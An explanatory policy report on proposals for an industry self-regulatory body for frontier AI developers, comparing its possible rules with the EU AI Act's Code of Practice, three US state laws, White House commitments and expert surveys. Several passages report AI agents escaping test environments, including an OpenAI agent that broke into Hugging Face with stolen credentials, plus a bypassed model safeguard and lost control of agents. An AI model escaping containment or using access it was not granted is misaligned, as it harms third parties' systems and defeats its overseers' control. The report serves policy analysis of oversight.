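# What Self-Regulatory Rules for Frontier AI Developers Could Require: Red Teaming, Testing Periods, Safety Budgets, Disclosure and Audits

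## Self-regulation of frontier AI: who would write the rules and what has been proposed

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, they largely decide for themselves how to test a new model and when to release it, under safety policies that they wrote and can change. Under self-regulation, the industry would replace those policies with firmer common rules, pay for a body to enforce them, and accept that body's decisions, without leaving all regulation to a government agency.

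A private body of this kind is called a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. If a government agency approves its rules and can overrule it, it is a supervised SRO. The United States already has supervised SROs for stockbrokers, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. In 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary each backed some version of one for frontier AI. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning their own SRO, which no agency would supervise.

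### How FINRA works

Nearly all of these plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made a detailed case for copying FINRA in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare.

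FINRA's power starts with mandatory membership. A company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, and so which rulebook to follow, but a brokerage firm and all its registered representatives must join FINRA before they can trade securities. FINRA's rules therefore reach at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

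FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale revision must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also edit an SRO's rules itself, though *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) notes that it rarely does. Some such control is legally necessary because, under the US private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until the government has approved them. FINRA's board is a further check, since public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, currently outnumber industry governors 12 to 10.

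FINRA's staff examine member firms, monitor their operations and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group that coordinates work on risk, loosely resembles this kind of body. When Thomas wrote, its members included every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI. But a company can leave at any time, no statute backs the group, and no agency reviews what it does.

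### Why a developer might want its rivals under the same rule

If a developer spends longer on safety, it releases its model later. It then loses customers to whoever released first, and may lose investors who would have paid for the computing power behind its next model. Every company therefore has a reason to trim its testing a little, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Thomas notes that Anthropic dropped a promise about the safety of new releases, explaining that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release.

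Anthropic's explanation calls for some caution, since a company that drops a promise has reason to blame its rivals. But Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing laboratory Google DeepMind, describes the same pressure. He spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading developers in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees. He argued in September that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

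If Hassabis and Thomas are right about the pressure, a rule that binds everyone lets companies be cautious without giving rivals extra weeks to get ahead. For this to work, the companies need legal permission to coordinate, and the rule has to cover every serious competitor. Congress gave FINRA's members that permission by statute, but AI developers lack it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has said he is "deeply suspicious" of their requests for an antitrust exemption. A body that bound only four American companies would leave each of them exposed to a Chinese developer whose models were nearly as good. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems.

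Thomas gives practical reasons for having a private body write the rules. The developers hold most of the knowledge needed to judge a model, much of it proprietary or in the heads of their staff. A government agency struggles to hire such people at government salaries; Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at $1 million a year. Models also change faster than Congress or the courts can revise a rule. For the harms that the companies themselves warn about, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, a court award after the event comes too late. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same funding, salaries and speed, but replies that it has never done so, while it has repeatedly combined these features in SROs.

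FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. A supervisor could watch so few companies closely, but each would have far more influence within the body than a brokerage firm has in FINRA. Thomas would therefore have the companies elect their governors together, instead of giving each firm a seat, and give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. He would also collect the body's funding from providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

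### What the rules would contain

Thomas's April article has only one sentence on what the rules would contain. An SRO could impose "red teaming requirements, minimum pre-deployment testing periods, minimum revenue allocation to safety", as well as "public disclosure of safety protocols, and third-party auditing". In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm or get past its safeguards. A testing period is a minimum time between giving testers access to a model and releasing it. The revenue rule would require a developer to spend at least a fixed share of its revenue on safety. Disclosure means publishing what the company tests for and what it does when a test goes badly. In an audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks whether the company does what it has published.

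A developer that released a model in breach of these rules could face a fine, a temporary suspension of the model or, in an extreme case, a ban from the business. Thomas does not specify the number of days, the percentage of revenue or the depth of the audit. Most later proposals are just as brief on these points and devote far more space to who should sit on the board.

### The proposals of 2026

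Events in June moved the idea from law journals into company policy. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and that, by Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no published procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, first released its next model only to government-vetted partners.

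On 25 June Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that links to Thomas's article. The FARO would be a private body under a federal department, which could be Commerce, Treasury or Energy, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Each developer would publish a safety framework that sets out its risk thresholds and the measures it takes when a model crosses one. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework, and an outside audit firm would check this once a year.

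The terms of that check favour the company. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could address their findings before the report became final. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public could read the framework but not the auditor's opinion of how well the company had followed it. It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory at first. The white paper compares the FARO to bodies whose rules bind their members, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's summary of the plan, describes the FARO verifying "independent, voluntary audits".

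Hassabis followed on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA. The body would run tests itself, together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. It would also encourage several practices that Thomas would make obligatory, including publishing technical details and "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", for which the essay gives no figure. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a majority-independent board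 and hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day or so, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's FINRA for AI with Amodei's equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He said international standards bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that where compliance is voluntary "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

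Later in the same week as the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration had a similar plan. According to the Bloomberg text in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Outsiders did not know what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or how the SEC would supervise companies that were not yet publicly traded. Thomas doubted that the SEC was the right choice because it knows how to oversee an SRO but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon. He would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests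 frontier models.

The government route then stalled. According to 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. OpenAI had already confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information published the first description of it on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body would have no government oversight, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of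 early December 2026, there was no reliable report that it had launched.

Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The working group wants it to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Members were still debating whether the Authority should test models itself, because CAISI already does some of that work but some members think it has too few resources. The plan includes testing and auditing from Thomas's list of obligations, but no account of it mentions a spending floor or a minimum testing period. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

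This last gap matters more than it would in Google's or Hassabis's plan. Without a statute, the Authority could not compel a company to join or make its rules law, and the developer that most wants to cut corners could stay out or leave. The Authority would resemble FINRA only in that the industry would fund it and write its rules. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, does not supply the missing legal force. It is voluntary and, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" when model generations were only weeks apart.

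Governments have divided over the same point. In November a group of experts advising California's governor recommended that the state, and not the companies, set baseline standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, and hold the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, chose to help the industry along. In AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it offers its expertise to a common effort on standards and disclaims any wish to mandate requirements. (The same post names an American partner, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.)

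### Which developers the rules would bind

Each of these bodies needs a definition of a frontier developer. The simplest is based on the amount of computation used in training, and the usual proposal is to bind any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications on decimal numbers). Thomas would start with this threshold because it can be used immediately and only a handful of models exceed it. Google accepts it as a placeholder.

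Both regard it as a poor measure of danger because the amount of computation used to train a model reveals little about what the model can do. A very large training run may produce a model with no special skill in biology or hacking, and a company with better methods may produce a dangerous model with computation well below the threshold. Google would have the FARO or the government's standards institute promptly write a replacement based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would not count computation at all and would call a model frontier-class if it reached set scores on benchmarks. However, scores on capability tests depend on how hard the testers work to draw out what the model can do. Other definitions are based on the company. Anthropic has proposed a combination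 of financial triggers, and Thomas's April article mentions revenue and research spending alongside computing power.

Whoever sets the threshold for coverage also decides which companies pay and vote. Thomas would have the supervising agency set it, arguing that established companies would otherwise choose one that suited them. He would also let the agency name individual companies that had arranged their affairs to stay below the threshold. Hassabis leaves the benchmarks to the standards body. In the planned Standards Authority, the companies would write the rules with no agency to check them. Early indications were that Meta and many developers of open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) would fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later.

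Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas answers one version of this complaint by arguing that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance hardly keeps anyone out. But Gomez objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, and low compliance costs don't resolve that. An inexpensive rule can still favor the companies that wrote it, for instance by requiring tests they already run.

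Foreign developers would be even harder to regulate. Hassabis wants the rules to apply to models from any country but doesn't explain how an American body would make a Chinese company follow them. Thomas would deny foreign firms a vote and put the duty on businesses in the United States, so a cloud provider could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified the American version. The supervising agency would keep a register of open models that had passed its tests. Thomas admits that a determined individual would get around these rules and that they would work mainly on business customers.

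### Rules on process and rules on outcome

A regulator can set process rules, which tell a developer what to do, or outcome rules, which tell it what result to achieve. "Run this set of biological-weapons tests before release and file the results" is a process rule. "Do not release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" is an outcome rule. Thomas gives a hypothetical case that needs both. If a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer must run further tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The duty to run the tests and submit the results is a process rule, but "inadequate" refers to an outcome, and someone has to define it.

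Process rules are much easier to check than outcome rules, because an examiner can see from a company's records whether it ran a test, on what date and for how long. Thomas's main objection to a rival scheme, regulatory markets, is that outcomes are harder to check. Under that scheme, a government-organised expert group would set only outcomes and license private auditors to check them. To find out whether the auditors' verdicts were reliable, the group would have to build and run its own tests, duplicating their work. Thomas suggests that an SRO could audit the companies itself, or keep the outside auditors and hold companies to process rules.

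That argument about the cost of checking leaves open how much a process rule improves safety, because a developer can run every required test and still release a dangerous model if the tests are weak or out of date. For this reason, Google's plan would have auditors begin with "procedural" audits of whether a company followed its own framework, then move on to "substantive" ones when agreed benchmarks existed. Hassabis would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and have the body develop some that developers never see in advance. It is uncertain whether an SRO would keep up such work. Thomas expects that a body left to itself would write one set of rules to satisfy its statute and then stop. He wants the supervising agency to be able to demand a new rule by a deadline and write it if the SRO fails to.

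All five obligations on Thomas's list regulate process. Unless a rule also sets a standard for results, a company could meet it in full with a model that nobody ought to release. Each obligation therefore raises three questions. The first is what the rule would have to specify, such as when a testing period starts or which salaries count as safety spending. The second is who would check compliance, and whether they would see the model and internal records or only what the company chose to hand over. The third is how a developer could comply only on paper, for example by giving a red team two days and no tools, or by publishing a protocol too vague to breach.

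## What existing codes and laws already require

Existing laws and commitments already include some of Thomas's five obligations. The European Union has a statute for the most capable models and a detailed code for complying with it. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the White House has twice had the companies sign commitments, in 2023 and in September 2026. A self-regulatory body would start from these texts, and its rules would add most where the texts leave gaps.

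The text of a code or law shows what a company promised or a legislature ordered, but checking whether the company complied requires its testing records, the documents it later published, or an outsider with access to both.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts, and report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) does not specify how long the tests should last, what methods to use, how much to spend or who would check compliance. A company could have met the testing commitment by having a few outside experts test a system for an afternoon.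 The companies also did not promise to publish their rules for deciding whether a system was safe enough to release.

Sixteen companies made that further promise in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. They included developers from France, South Korea and China as well as the large American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting a threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold. The promise describes a release gate, a rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes a stated check. But each company set its own threshold and judged its own models against it, and the commitments gave governments no power to penalise a company that broke them.

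### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union went further and put red teaming into a statute. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, to assess and reduce their risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 55 leaves most of the detail open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one way to comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers frontier models.

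Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may use other appropriate methods to show that it meets the Act. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to it.

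The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is stricter about the effort put into evaluations than about the method. It mentions red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps human users. Whatever method they choose, signatories must match the elicitation that a plausible wrongdoer could manage. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it tools or training it further. If a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, it must also test those safeguards against people trying to break them.

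The chapter is also the only one of these texts to suggest a least time for testing. Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the drafters give "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks. But it is an example, so a signatory that allowed ten days could still argue that ten were enough for a familiar test. The passage also differs from the testing period in the American proposals, because the 20 days are working time for the team, with no fixed start and no rule about which version of the model the team must have. A signatory does have to finish its full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, so most of those days should fall before release. (In practice, outside testers' time has ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days.)

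Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already passed. The company shows this partly through light benchmarks on which the new model scores no higher than the earlier one. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, because companies release flagships for their higher scores. The second exception is for a company that looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

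After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Both protections apply only if evaluators follow set conditions, such as not disrupting the service. Illinois's law, the most demanding of the American texts, has no equivalent protection for outside testers.

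The Code also lets a signatory go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, by criteria that it wrote and justified itself. Those criteria must include measurable tiers of capability and a safety margin for what tests may have missed. This rule is stronger than the Seoul promise because a regulator reads the justification. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, receives the company's unredacted framework, along with a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can let the company file the full report up to 15 business days late. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where managing systemic risk requires them.

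Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing risk "appropriate" staff, funds, information and computing power, but the commitment doesn't specify an amount or a share of spending. Each company assesses at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, with outside assurance "as appropriate". The required outside evaluators test models rather than check whether the company followed its own rules.

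### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the nation's first law on frontier model developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in stages over 2027 and 2028.

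The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York also requires that the model's computing power cost more than $100 million. All three laws concern "catastrophic" risk, which in California and Illinois means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's figure for deaths and injuries is 100 people. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the other two states give them 72 hours.

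Each law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would require a company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and its use of outside testers. The Act does not mention red teaming, and it lets the company choose its own thresholds. The company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments for each new model "before, or concurrently with" release. It can therefore publish the report on launch day, and the Act sets no minimum testing period.

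A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. The state can therefore enforce a private standard that a company adopts, because one of the framework's ten topics is how the company takes up "industry-consensus best practices". If a self-regulatory body adopted a 20-day testing period and a developer wrote it into its framework, the Illinois attorney general could sue the developer for testing for only ten days. But the company can rewrite its framework, with 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one.

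Only Illinois requires an outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and be signed by the lead auditor. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

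The auditor checks the company's compliance with the Act, which includes compliance with its own framework. An auditor could find perfect compliance with a framework whose thresholds were far too high. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes all the state laws on the same grounds, because they require developers to have frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks' content, and that only the government decide whether each framework meets them.

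The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois and New York can collect up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and California up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

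OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, urges Congress to adopt the common core of the three state laws, including annual audits, and then to override state laws on the same risks. It also proposes mandatory testing by CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the agency missed a statutory deadline. This would in effect set a maximum testing period, whereas Thomas wants a minimum.

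### The June order and the White House Accord

The federal texts of 2026 are voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it is about cybersecurity, including work with companies to harden public and private information systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Its main provision for frontier developers is a framework under which they can give the government early access to new models, with a central role for the National Security Agency (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). The order partly restored what Trump had abolished on his first day in office in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order placing mandatory duties on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

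Goryachev, writing on a personal website, reports that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were taking part by early August and that the testing window is up to 30 days before public release. Hassabis's July essay gives the same figure. If that figure is right, the framework limits how early the government may ask for a model but sets no minimum testing period, so a developer could hand one over two days before launch and still comply.

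The government has more power over releases than the voluntary order suggests. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to models already on sale. A developer can meet every published requirement and still face a hold that no published rule describes. Even a company that dislikes regulation therefore has some reason to want a written procedure.

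Under the White House Accord of 29 September, each signatory is to run internal controls that track what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. A team inside the company checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

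The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this requirement to incidents that signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. As Business Standard points out, the text does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. It leaves standards to regular meetings of the signatories, a role similar to the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic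 envision for their own Standards Authority.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

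The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards it will be audited against. Some companies have moved early, including OpenAI, which has signed agreements with four outside assessors and counts this work towards its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

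### The instruments compared

The table compares each instrument with the five obligations. "Binding" means a public authority can penalise a breach, and "voluntary" means a company chose to accept the duty. "Absent" means the text does not contain the duty, though it may contain a related one. For example, the state laws require risk assessments but leave the method to the developer.

| Instrument | Red teaming | Minimum testing period | Safety spending floor | Public safety protocols | Third-party audit |
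|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Voluntary (reports on models only) | Absent |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding, under the Act | Voluntary (20 business days, as an example) | Absent | Voluntary (summaries) | Absent (outside model tests are voluntary) |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent |
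| New York RAISE Act | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding from 2027 | Absent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding from 2028 | Binding from 2028 |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary (government review) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary (roadmap for controls only) | Voluntary |

No existing code or law sets a minimum for safety spending. The Code's call for "appropriate" resources comes closest, but an examiner would struggle to find a company in breach of that word alone. Public frameworks have the strongest legal basis, with laws in three states, although companies may not always follow what they publish. An industry body that set binding rules on testing periods or spending would be the first to do so.

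### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office has had formal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and, as a last resort, have it recalled. The European Commission (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a first tool of choice.

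The largest American case relies on none of the instruments in the table. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general then demanded answers, arguing that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

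According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety.

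The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and by letting its agents into other people's systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of testing unsafely.

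None of the claims is under SB 53, and the wording of the state laws suggests why. In the Illinois text, which largely follows California's, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident that reached a court, a break-in at a hosting company with no reported injuries, was serious but well short of the catastrophes the laws target, and it does not easily fit either description.

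Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which would give a far larger total. The more serious threats to OpenAI are a court order to change how it tests and the loss of any profits the court ties to the alleged misconduct.

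According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the first point, but a shared problem is no defence to a charge of misleading the public. No court had ruled on the suit by early December.

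The Federal Trade Commission is taking a similar approach. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, under its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. Neither the FTC nor Bonta needs a frontier AI statute, because a company can be liable for making false public statements about its safety practices. Voluntary promises can therefore create legal liability, which gives developers' lawyers a reason to make future ones shorter and vaguer.

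## Which rules experts and the public say they want

An industry body that set a minimum testing period or minimum safety spending would have no statute to copy, but it could look to surveys for agreement among experts or voters. Researchers asked panels of experts about several of Thomas's five obligations in 2023 and 2024, and American pollsters asked voters about testing, disclosure and the speed of AI development throughout 2026.

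### Two surveys of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists on what "AGI labs", such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran in April and May 2023, before the White House had collected its first voluntary commitments. Of the 92 specialists invited, 51 (55%) responded. They rated 30 compulsory statements and up to 20 optional ones on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows about 13 to 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many optional ones they answered.

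*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, 25% of the 303 approached, from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias. They also chose up to ten measures they would combine.

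The table matches each obligation to the closest item in the two surveys. The last column shows how many experts agreed, from the kind of risk with the fewest agreeing to the kind with the most.

| Obligation | Closest statement, Schuett and colleagues | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Closest measure, Uuk and colleagues | Agreed it would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Commission external red teams before release | 98% | 82% | No separate measure | n/a |
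| Minimum testing period | None | n/a | n/a | None | n/a |
| Safety spending floor | Have a significant fraction of staff work on safety | 96% | 73% | Safety versus capabilities investments | 62–79% |
| Public safety protocols | Publish the strategy for keeping systems safe | 90% | 49% | Transparent governance structures | 61–67% |
| Third-party audit (of the model) | Commission model audits before release | 98% | 84% | Third-party model audits before release | 62–87% |
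| Third-party audit (of the company) | Commission audits of governance structures | 86% | 46% | External assessment of testing procedures | 63–83% |
| Risk assessment before release (not on Thomas's list) | Take extensive measures to assess risks | 98% | 92% | Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |

Outside audits of a model have as much expert support as anything on Thomas's list. In the 2023 survey, 43 people strongly agreed with audits, 42 with red teaming and 37 with safety staffing. The two statements that the fewest people strongly agreed with, on publishing a safety strategy and auditing governance, were optional, and fewer than 40 people answered each.

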